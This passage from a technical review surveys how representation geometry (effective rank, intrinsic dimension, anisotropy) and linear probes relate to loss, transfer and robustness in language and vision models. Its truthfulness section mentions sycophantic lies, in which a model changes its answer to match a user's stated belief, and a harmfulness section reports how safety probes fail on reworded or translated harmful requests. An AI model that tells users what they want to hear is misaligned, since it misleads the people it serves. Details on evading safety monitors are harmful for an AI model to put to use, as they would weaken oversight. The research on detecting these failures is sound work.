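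These tests show that a narrow output layer limits how good a model can be. They don't explain why a model would get worse late in training, since its width never changes. Geometry also doesn't match saturation perfectly. Loss rose in the 410-million-weight model too, but the last layer's vectors became strongly aligned only in models with 160 million weights or fewer.

### A matched model that did not degrade

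Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether the softmax bottleneck explains saturation by training a 14-million-weight model in the style of OLMo, another open family, with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The architectures differed only in that Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, while the new model runs them in sequence. Near the end of training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo-style model. The two models have the same width, so the softmax bottleneck alone can't explain saturation.

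In another OLMo-style run, which used less text and smaller batches, rank fell much lower but loss still didn't rise, so low rank isn't sufficient for saturation either. Kulkarni and colleagues also say it isn't necessary, but this comparison can't show that because the only model that degraded also lost rank. A sudden fall in rank could still be a warning sign, since rank fell abruptly in Pythia-14M and gradually in the OLMo-style run. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that parallel attention contributes to the problem, but they haven't tested this.

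### 108 models with varied training settings

Most of the paper's evidence comes from 108 models trained on the Pile, in six sizes from 4 to 75 million weights, excluding embeddings. Within each size, the researchers varied batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate and the amount of training text, mostly one at a time. The paper's list of runs includes the baseline in all five sweeps, so the 18 models of each size cover only 14 distinct settings.

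The table gives Spearman correlations between effective rank and loss. A negative value means that higher rank is associated with lower loss. The controlled columns hold model size and training settings fixed.

| Loss measured on | Unembedding matrix, raw | Unembedding matrix, controlled | Representations, raw | Representations, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
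| Code from another collection | −0.67 | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| The Pile, after quantization | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| The Pile, after the same fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 | 0.88 | −0.05 |

The raw correlations are strong, but most of them nearly disappear with the controls. For representations, the raw correlations have the opposite sign, so higher rank goes with higher loss. Model size probably explains this, because Kulkarni and colleagues express rank as a share of the width, and smaller models seem to fill a larger share. Adjusting the Pile loss only for model size and amount of text reduces the correlation from 0.77 to −0.01.

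The strength of the correlation that remains after controls is uncertain. For the unembedding matrix and loss on the Pile, the paper reports −0.13 in one analysis and −0.26 in another. Adjusting with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training text, leaves a correlation of −0.72. But this adjustment barely changes the raw correlation for any of the geometric measures, so it may not have removed the effect of size.

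The relationship is also loose across individual models. Among the 28-million-weight models with a loss near 5, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix ranged from about 40% to 80% of the width.

Loss on code increased almost linearly with loss on the Pile, so loss on the Pile predicted performance on code much better than rank did. This was a fairly mild test, since the Pile itself contains code. After fine-tuning, neither rank nor the original loss reliably predicted performance. Models also ended up with similar losses on the Pile regardless of their original rank, so rank was little help in predicting how much they would forget. Still, the models with the lowest ranks, which were trained with weak weight decay, tended to do best on the Pile even after fine-tuning.

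Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, gave the best evidence that low rank can be harmful. Among the 4-million-weight models, those with lower rank almost always had higher loss after quantization. Some models trained with weak weight decay performed well before quantization and very badly after it. But weak weight decay also lets individual weights grow large, which could make them harder to store accurately, so rank may not be the cause.

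Training settings affected rank in ways that often had little to do with performance:

- Larger batches consistently raised rank, while loss first fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the updates from small batches and push many rows of $W$ in similar directions.
- Stronger weight decay also raised rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay.
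- Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, instead of close to zero, gave higher rank and higher loss.
- More training text gave higher rank and lower loss, but the batch size grew from 32 to 512 along with the amount of text, so the rise in rank may partly be an effect of batch size.

In the 4-million-weight model, using the same matrix for input and output tokens raised the effective rank from 49% to 56% of the width but worsened the loss from 6.68 to 6.78. In the 75-million-weight model, it raised the rank from 85% to 88% and slightly improved the loss, from 4.62 to 4.59.

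The main limitation is that all these models are tiny by current standards. When Kulkarni and colleagues analyzed each size separately, the controlled correlation was −0.48 and statistically significant for the largest models. For the five smaller sizes, it was between 0.02 and −0.26 and never significant. Each estimate uses 18 models and four or five control variables, so the apparent strengthening with size could be chance. It could also arise because the batches in the study were more often too large for small models, and overly large batches kept their rank high while hurting their performance. But if the relationship does strengthen with size, we can infer little from the weak results for small models about models with billions of weights.

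### Isotropy and cosine similarity

Effective rank is not the only measure of how evenly vectors spread out. A set of vectors is isotropic if it has no preferred direction. One common test, the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, is close to 1 when they all point the same way. Another test computes, for each eigenvector $c$ of $W^\top W$,

$$Z(c) = \sum_i e^{\langle c, w_i\rangle}$$

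and divides the smallest $Z$ by the largest, so that 1 means perfectly even.

In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, this ratio was usually close to 0.5 and depended mainly on weight decay. Its correlation with loss, controlling for training settings, was −0.28 on the Pile and −0.16 on code. Cosine similarity mostly rose as rank fell and added little information. Kulkarni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which making models more isotropic often didn't improve them significantly.

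One reason not to expect much from any of these measures on the unembedding matrix is that they can change without affecting the model's predictions. Adding the same vector $u$ to every row of $W$ changes every token's score by the same amount, $\langle u, h\rangle$, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But if the rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), adding (10, 0) to each one raises their average cosine from −0.33 to 0.99 and lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.27. Weight decay penalizes a large shared component like this, which may partly explain why weight decay raises rank.

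### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the rank of last-token representations in much larger models. They used public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion, which had trained on about 4 trillion tokens. While loss fell almost steadily throughout training, rank collapsed during learning-rate warmup, then grew two- to threefold, and later declined. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, rank went through further rises and falls late in training.

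Li and colleagues then compared these phases with the Pythia models' abilities. They measured memorization with a predictor that finds the longest phrase in the training data that matches the current text and looks up which tokens followed it. As rank rose, the models' probabilities agreed more closely with this predictor, and the agreement peaked near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions improved mostly afterwards, while rank was falling. The researchers conclude that models first learn short phrases and later learn to use longer contexts.

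Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases, so you can't tell from a change in rank alone whether a model is improving. The timing of the phases fits TriviaQA better, but this evidence has the usual weakness of comparisons between checkpoints. The Pythia models also aren't independent replications, because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

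In a simplified linear model, the later fall in rank appeared only when some tokens were more common than others, the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, and training used the usual cross-entropy loss rather than squared error. This may explain why rank changes in phases, but it doesn't show that the phases cause any ability to emerge.

One experiment changed the representations directly. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of SciQ questions correctly, and 84.9% after the ten principal components with the most variance were removed. With only those ten components, accuracy was 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Results for five other models were similar. The low accuracy is unsurprising, since keeping only ten components discards nearly all of the components. The result of removing the ten is more informative, because they have the largest shares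 in the effective-rank formula, yet the model hardly needs them for this task.

### Rank after pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, during three stages of the further training that developers usually give a language model before releasing it. Effective rank rose first during supervised fine-tuning, which uses example instructions with good answers. It rose again during direct preference optimization, which then trained the model to favour the answer that people preferred from each pair. It finally fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics questions.

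They associate the rise in rank with a better fit to the fine-tuning data and less robustness to other data. Their evidence for the loss of robustness comes from a different model, OLMo-2-1B. They took checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached lower loss on held-out conversations from this dataset but higher loss on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

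In a related comparison, another language model judged the answers of the models trained on Anthropic-HH against those of models trained on AlpacaFarm. The Anthropic-HH models' win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on. The base model's rank rose over the same period, but the longer pretraining could also explain the drop, since other researchers had already found that very long pretraining makes models more sensitive to fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't test whether the increase in rank during fine-tuning itself reduces robustness.

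For reinforcement learning, the researchers used problems from a mathematics competition and counted a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. After 2,400 training steps, the model solved more problems than the starting model when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. This can happen when training makes a model more consistent. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem on 2% of its attempts. The first solves 50% of the problems with either 16 or 256 attempts, while the second solves about 28% with 16 and more than 99% with 256.

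Li and colleagues suggest that higher rank helps a model search for solutions. But rewarding correct answers could make a model's answers less varied and its representations more compact without either causing the other. Testing their suggestion would require changing the rank while keeping the rewards the same.

### Entropy and dimension across layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared how useful the representations from every layer of several language models were for 32 other tasks, such as sorting and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

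They related this to prompt entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank of the token vectors within a single text. In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers, and all the metrics they tested were strongly associated with task scores across layers. They measured the association with distance correlation, which detects curved relationships but doesn't show whether they are positive or negative. An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and scores on a broad knowledge test across most layers of Llama-3-8B, so lower entropy tended to go with better performance.

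The dip in entropy can't fully explain why intermediate layers do better. BERT, which reads text in both directions, keeps its entropy high throughout, and Mamba, which doesn't use attention, has a fairly flat curve, yet both still did better with intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to next-token prediction, partly because an image model trained to predict the next patch had one too, while the four other image models they tested worked best near the last layer. Mamba is a counterexample to this, since it also predicts the next token.

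Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, seem to report the opposite pattern. They applied the Gride estimator to five models with about 7 billion weights each and found a peak in estimated intrinsic dimension. In most of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was largely over by layer 20. The estimates stayed low when the words in the text were shuffled, and the peak grew during training, so the peak seems to depend on learned features of language.

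Skean and colleagues measure the vectors of all the tokens in one text, while Cheng and colleagues measure the last-token vectors of 10,000 texts. The spread can be low within texts and high between them if each text forms a tight cluster and the clusters lie far apart in many directions. Schulte and Rügamer point to a difference of this kind in Llama, where another team found that vectors from the same text became more similar from layer to layer, while last-token vectors from different texts did not. By Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, Cheng and colleagues' rising estimates can't be true dimensions, so the peak may reflect how evenly variance is spread between texts.

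The peak does mark a change in what probes can recover. In earlier layers, small nonlinear probes could recover surface details such as text length. At the peak, they recovered these details much less well but were good at detecting swapped words and implausible sentences. Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also reached their full accuracy at the peak. They stayed accurate in later layers, where the estimated dimension was much lower. The peak therefore marks where transfer to these tasks first works well, but the results don't show that transfer needs high dimension.

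Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak were better at predicting the next token (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting point and the prediction error, with $p = 0.01$). Models with a higher peak also predicted better, but less clearly (−0.46, $p = 0.09$). These figures come from 15 combinations of five models and three text collections. If each model counts once, as it probably should, only a perfect rank correlation would be significant at the 5% level.

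The location of the useful layers depends on the method. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani and colleagues had found the most semantic information in layers with low intrinsic dimension. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors and used nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues trained probes on last-token vectors.

### Local dimension during fine-tuning

Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, estimated the dimension around each token by applying TwoNN to neighbourhoods of 128 token vectors, then averaged the results. They trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on dialogues from the MultiWOZ dataset. The average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out MultiWOZ dialogues, but changed by only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia. The measure can therefore indicate which kind of text a model has adapted to, but this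 test doesn't show how well the model performs on any of these texts.

Fine-tuning lowered intrinsic dimension in this study but raised effective rank in Li and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because a set of points can vary in fewer directions locally while spreading over more directions overall. The studies also used different models, texts and tokens.

Ruppik and colleagues trained tiny models to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 197, using between 10% and 50% of all possible sums as training examples. Every model soon answered its training examples almost perfectly, but only those trained on more than 20% of the sums later learned to solve new ones, a delayed success called grokking. In the models that grokked, the local dimension of the training examples first rose and then dropped, and the drop began at about the time accuracy on new sums started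 to improve.

The result is useful because training accuracy couldn't distinguish the successful runs from the others. But a drop in local dimension that coincides with the improvement is a sign that generalization has started, not the advance warning that Ruppik and colleagues claim. They also report that local dimension in an emotion-recognition task fell at first and then rose as the model began to overfit. A fall in local dimension is therefore a plausible sign of generalization within one training run. The absolute values are harder to trust on tasks like modular addition, where Kam and colleagues' perfectly accurate network had an estimated dimension larger than its width.

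### From text to time series

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, tested a more distant kind of transfer. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast series of numbers, and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. When all the weights could change, the random network needed 6.8 times as many training steps to match the pretrained one. When they adjusted only the pretrained model's attention layers, using updates of very low rank, the ratio was still 5.2.

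Roger and colleagues argue that pretraining on language creates a geometry that suits other sequences, so the model only has to adapt a few existing directions. The speed of learning and the success of low-rank updates fit this account, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully ruled out other causes, such as weights that are already well scaled for training. They used one model and one collection of time series.

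On time series, the effective rank of the representations, averaged over layers, fell from about 440 to 10 in the random network and from about 50 to 27 in the pretrained one. Forecasts improved in both networks, and the random network's high initial rank gave it no advantage. In the pretrained network, rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones.

The same fine-tuning also lowered the pretrained network's rank on ordinary text from about 165 to 25. On that text, the network became steadily worse at predicting words as its rank fell.

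## Do linearly represented concepts carry over to new conditions?

People usually train a linear probe on one set of inputs and then use it on others. The probe can fail on the new inputs even when it works well on the original ones. For example, the DINOv3 position probes explained about half as much variance when the drawing style changed. Whether a probe transfers depends largely on whether the concept has the same direction in both conditions.

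### The abstraction score

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with an abstraction score, a term from neuroscience. To score the concept of shape, they subtract the average representation of red circles from that of red squares, do the same for blue shapes, and take the cosine between the two difference vectors:

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

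A score of 1 means that the step from the class average for circles to the class average for squares has the same direction in both colors, which is linearity in the directional sense.

In the following invented example, every image lies within 0.4 of its class average:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Square | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |

Shape is perfectly separable within each color, but the difference vectors are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so the score is 0. A probe trained on red shapes classifies a shape as a square when its first coordinate exceeds 1. It classifies every blue shape as a circle and is right half the time. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because blue squares and blue circles have the same average first coordinate.

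A probe trained on both colors could instead classify every image correctly by checking whether the first two coordinates add up to more than 1. So a score of 0 predicts that a probe trained in one context will fail in the other, but a single probe may still work for both.

Yang and colleagues also derive the error in the new context. For a probe that uses $u_{\text{red}}$ as its weights, with the threshold moved to the midpoint between the blue averages, the error is approximately

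$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of blue images of one shape along the probe's direction. If the blue averages are $4\sigma$ apart, the error is 2% at a score of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. The formula closely matched the measured error of a deep network trained on synthetic data.

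The error depends on the distance between the averages as well as the score. If the averages are $8\sigma$ apart, a score of 0.5 also gives an error of 2%. Keeping the old threshold may give a much higher error than the formula implies.

### What raises the score during training

The theory gives an exact solution for the whole course of training of a two-layer linear network on data with two binary properties. It assumes that the data are symmetric across the four classes and that the output layer is always optimal for the current representation.

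Each class average then has a part $a_S$ that depends on shape and an interaction part $a_{SC}$ that changes sign with both shape and color. The difference vectors are $2(a_S + a_{SC})$ for red and $2(a_S - a_{SC})$ for blue. Since the theory takes the two parts to be perpendicular,

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert a_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert a_S\rVert^2}$$

If $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the same ratio for the inputs and the training targets, the score eventually settles at

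$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

The network's score reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction part, for example when the targets are separate labels for shape and color. With $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 1/4$, the inputs have a score of 0, the targets have a score of 0.6, and the network's score settles at 0.33.

Depth raises the final score when the targets score higher than the inputs. In this example, a network with five hidden layers would settle at 0.52. Small initial weights instead raise the score's peak during training to nearly 1, and the smaller they are, the longer the score stays there before falling. A network can therefore look perfectly abstract simply because training stopped before the score fell. Small ResNets trained on rendered shapes showed both effects.

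Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, ReLU and a sigmoid-like activation function never raise the score and usually lower it. To test this in real models, they removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the layer they measured. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Google's language model Gemma 4, it rose for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Probe accuracy on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average, so transfer improved little even when the score rose.

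### Three digits, dots, fingers and spheres

Sonthalia and colleagues asked whether vision models represent the change from 2 to 3 the same way in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dot patterns and rendered spheres. They tested 46 encoders on this and nine other concepts, including age, object type and cleanliness. For each concept, they estimated a direction in one kind of scene and compared it with the differences between the representations of matched images in another.

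A direction was more consistent than chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of scene, but in only 52.2% of tests between different kinds. The within-scene result means little, because chance is an easy baseline to beat here.

Results varied greatly between concepts. The share of significant cross-scene tests was 99.3% for dog versus horse but 46.9% for 2 versus 3 and 18.3% for dry versus wet. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that a dog's shape looks similar in a photograph and a sketch, whereas three fingers and the digit 3 share no obvious visual feature.

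Passing the test also doesn't mean that the directions are nearly parallel. Steps between individual images are noisy, which lowers the average cosine even when two kinds of scene share a direction. Dividing each cross-scene value by the within-scene value of the target scene roughly corrects for this and gives an estimate of the abstraction score for 2 versus 3:

| Model | Dots and spheres | Fingers and digits |
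|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (images and captions) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| MAE (fills in hidden parts of images) | 0.51 | not detected |
| DINOv3 (self-supervised) | 0.23 | not detected |
| Classifier trained with labels | about 0.1 | not detected |

Captions may explain why only CLIP and SigLIP connect fingers with digits, because the word "three" can appear in captions for both. The link between dots and spheres is weaker evidence of a concept of number, because more objects usually cover more of the picture, and a direction that encodes covered area would produce the same result.

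Directional linearity therefore holds within almost every kind of scene, but only about half the time across different kinds. Additive linearity is stricter, so it must also fail wherever the directions differ. When Sonthalia and colleagues used a direction from one kind of scene to classify images from another, models whose directions were more consistent across scenes were more accurate, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77 for number. They reset the threshold using five images per class from the new scene, so this tests only the direction.

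### Truthfulness in language models

Two studies of truthfulness probes seem to disagree. In one, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven question sets. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and the biology or mathematics ones. Training on six sets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh.

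Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. But on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's stated belief, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

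The results are compatible because Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training, while the successful joint probe had examples from every dataset. When they also trained on all seven tasks, their probe performed nearly as well as the task-specific ones. As in the example with colored shapes, a direction that works in every condition can exist even when training on only some of them doesn't find it, so its existence is of little help in detecting a new kind of lie.

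Transfer also depends on the model's training stage. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

Ordinary cosines between probes explained transfer only moderately well in both studies. Ying and colleagues got a far better fit by weighting the cosine with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the new data:

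$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it stays the same when an invertible linear map stretches the representation and the probes are adjusted to match.

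In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that a probe's similarity to a second probe, trained on the new condition, closely tracks how well the first one transfers, with fits of at least 93% across three models and 24 datasets. They also prove that the relationship should be nearly linear when the classes are balanced and the probe scores are roughly normal. But training the second probe requires labelled data from the new condition, which could also be used to measure the first probe's accuracy directly, so the similarity is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

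Low ordinary cosines are therefore weak evidence that probes won't transfer. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions for correct answers on three tasks had cosines of at most 0.31 with each other in five models, but many directions in which the data hardly vary could lower these cosines. Ordinary cosines predict transfer better in some settings. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), they correlated at 0.86 with transfer between hallucination datasets, though over only six pairs. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found moderately similar directions across benchmarks, along with strong transfer.

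In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad knowledge test than probes trained on that test's own questions.

### Harmful requests in new wording and languages

A probe for harmful requests can be accurate on the datasets used to train it but fail on new ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B that was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples from its training datasets. On new datasets, it correctly classified 94.6% of harmless requests but only 0.4% of harmful ones.

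A badly placed threshold could cause this, since the probe called almost everything harmless. Another test suggests that probes rely on wording. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. Probes still called most of these requests harmful. After the requests were paraphrased, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless.

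The choice of harmless examples can hide this problem. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English requests and tested them on translations, using the model Qwen2.5-7B. In one condition, the harmless requests came from an unrelated dataset. In the other, harmful and harmless requests had similar wording. The values are AUROCs:

| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Similar wording |
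|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The English classes are almost perfectly separable in both conditions, but in Amharic the probe is barely better than guessing when the wording is similar. Poor translation probably contributes to the Amharic result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu and 0.019 for Vietnamese with translations of similar quality. The study can't separate the effects of scarce training text and of splitting words into many tokens.

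Other harmfulness probes transfer better. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 on data from a new source, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on words alone. Their older probes performed near chance on requests that mix languages, and training on ten languages didn't help.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the AI security company Zenity come closest to changing the directions themselves. After each request, they added a short instruction to classify the message, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. In Gemma, this aligned the directions from different sources, and AUROC on a source left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction, leaving little room for improvement. The instruction may change more than the directions, but the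 result is what we would expect if shared directions help transfer.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe may not transfer to new conditions even if the concept it detects keeps the same direction. Suppose a network represents three concepts in two dimensions by adding the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). A probe for A is trained on only two combinations, A with B at (1, 1) and B with C at (−1, 0). If the probe's boundary is the line halfway between these points, the new combination of A with C, at (0, −1), falls on the same side as B with C, so the probe wrongly classifies A as absent.

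Adding A always moves the representation by (1, 0), so A's abstraction score is 1. The probe fails because C also moves the representation, and the training examples never included A and C together. Another linear rule, $x - y/2 > 1/4$, correctly detects A whenever at most two concepts are present, but the training data give no reason to prefer it.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study this problem under superposition, where a representation encodes many more concepts than it has dimensions. A concept can then be a direction in the representation even though no linear probe can read it out reliably. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear readout about 920. These figures ignore unknown constants, so they show how the requirements grow rather than how many dimensions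 a real model needs.

Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of concept directions and an encoder that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran simulations with known concepts and tested on combinations left out of training. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe, whatever the number of concepts. A slower method that searches for the best few directions separately for each input was about 97% accurate when given the true dictionary. When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for the probe, but it fell behind the probe with more concepts.

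The autoencoders failed mainly because many of the directions in their dictionary were wrong. Replacing the encoder with the slower search didn't help while the dictionary stayed the same. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the slower method, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for sparse autoencoders. This test contained no new combinations, so it is still unknown whether the failures in simulation occur in real language models.

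For a linear probe to transfer, the concept's direction must stay the same across conditions, and separability within one dataset is no evidence that it does. The probe must also learn that direction rather than something that merely accompanied the concept in training, so its training data should vary the wording, setting and other concepts as widely as possible.

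## Do dimension and rank predict robustness to shifted, corrupted or adversarial inputs?

A classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images often predicts its accuracy on shifted images very closely. Anyone with labelled test images can measure the ordinary accuracy, so effective rank and intrinsic dimension are useful predictors of robustness only if adding them makes the prediction more accurate.

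### Ordinary accuracy as the baseline

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on ordinary and shifted images for models ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They put both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the models usually lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

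| Training images | Shifted test images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
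| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the settings, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, but not away from it. Similarly, in Kulkarni and colleagues' language models, loss on the Pile predicted loss on code much better than rank did.

A strong correlation between a geometric measure and shifted accuracy is weak evidence by itself that the measure predicts robustness, because shifted accuracy can closely follow ordinary accuracy. If a linear fit between the two accuracies has an R² of 0.995, their correlation is 0.9975. A geometric measure that correlates at 0.88 with ordinary accuracy on the same scale must then have a correlation between 0.84 and 0.91 with shifted accuracy. A better test is whether the measure predicts which models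 lie above or below the fitted line.

Dimension and rank could add most where ordinary accuracy doesn't predict accuracy under shift. In a dataset of tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift, so choosing models by ordinary accuracy would miss the most robust ones.

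Methods that predict a model's performance well on artificial corruptions may not do so on natural shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that predict performance from unlabelled shifted data, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. One of them, a geometric method, measures how far the centers of the predicted classes lie from the overall center. Most of the ten did well on corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

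### Graphs built from one network's checkpoints

*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) reports very strong correlations between geometry and robustness across checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The study compared the geometry of each checkpoint's representations of ordinary images with the checkpoint's accuracy on shifted images.

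For each class, they built a graph that joins two images if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Closer pairs get larger weights. If $A$ is the table of weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the graph's normalized Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

Their measure of complexity is the logarithm of the product of $L$'s nonzero eigenvalues. Adding loops to a graph tends to raise it. Three points joined in a row with equal weights have nonzero eigenvalues of 1 and 2, which gives a complexity of 0.69. Joining the two ends makes a triangle, whose nonzero eigenvalues are both 1.5, and raises the complexity to 0.81.

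Their second measure, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, compares the neighbourhoods of two joined points $u$ and $v$:

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{m(u,v)}{d(u,v)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the points and $m$ is the smallest average distance over which $u$'s neighbours must move to match $v$'s. Curvature is positive when the neighbourhoods are closer together than the points themselves. Hazratian and Zia averaged both measures over the classes and compared them with simpler ones:

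| Measure | Rank correlation with shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy | +0.93 |
| Feature norm (the length of the vectors) | −0.91 |
| Graph complexity | −0.88 |
| Heat trace, another summary of the Laplacian's eigenvalues | +0.84 |
| How slowly a class's points merge into one cluster | −0.70 |
| Curvature | +0.68 |
| CKA, a measure of similarity between representations | +0.11 |

Anisotropy and feature norm did at least as well as the graph measures and are much easier to compute. The comparison leaves out ordinary test accuracy, which should predict accuracy on the newer CIFAR test sets almost perfectly, based on Miller and colleagues' results. Hazratian and Zia call their method label-free because it needs no labels for the shifted images, but it does need class labels for the ordinary images, and those are enough to measure ordinary accuracy.

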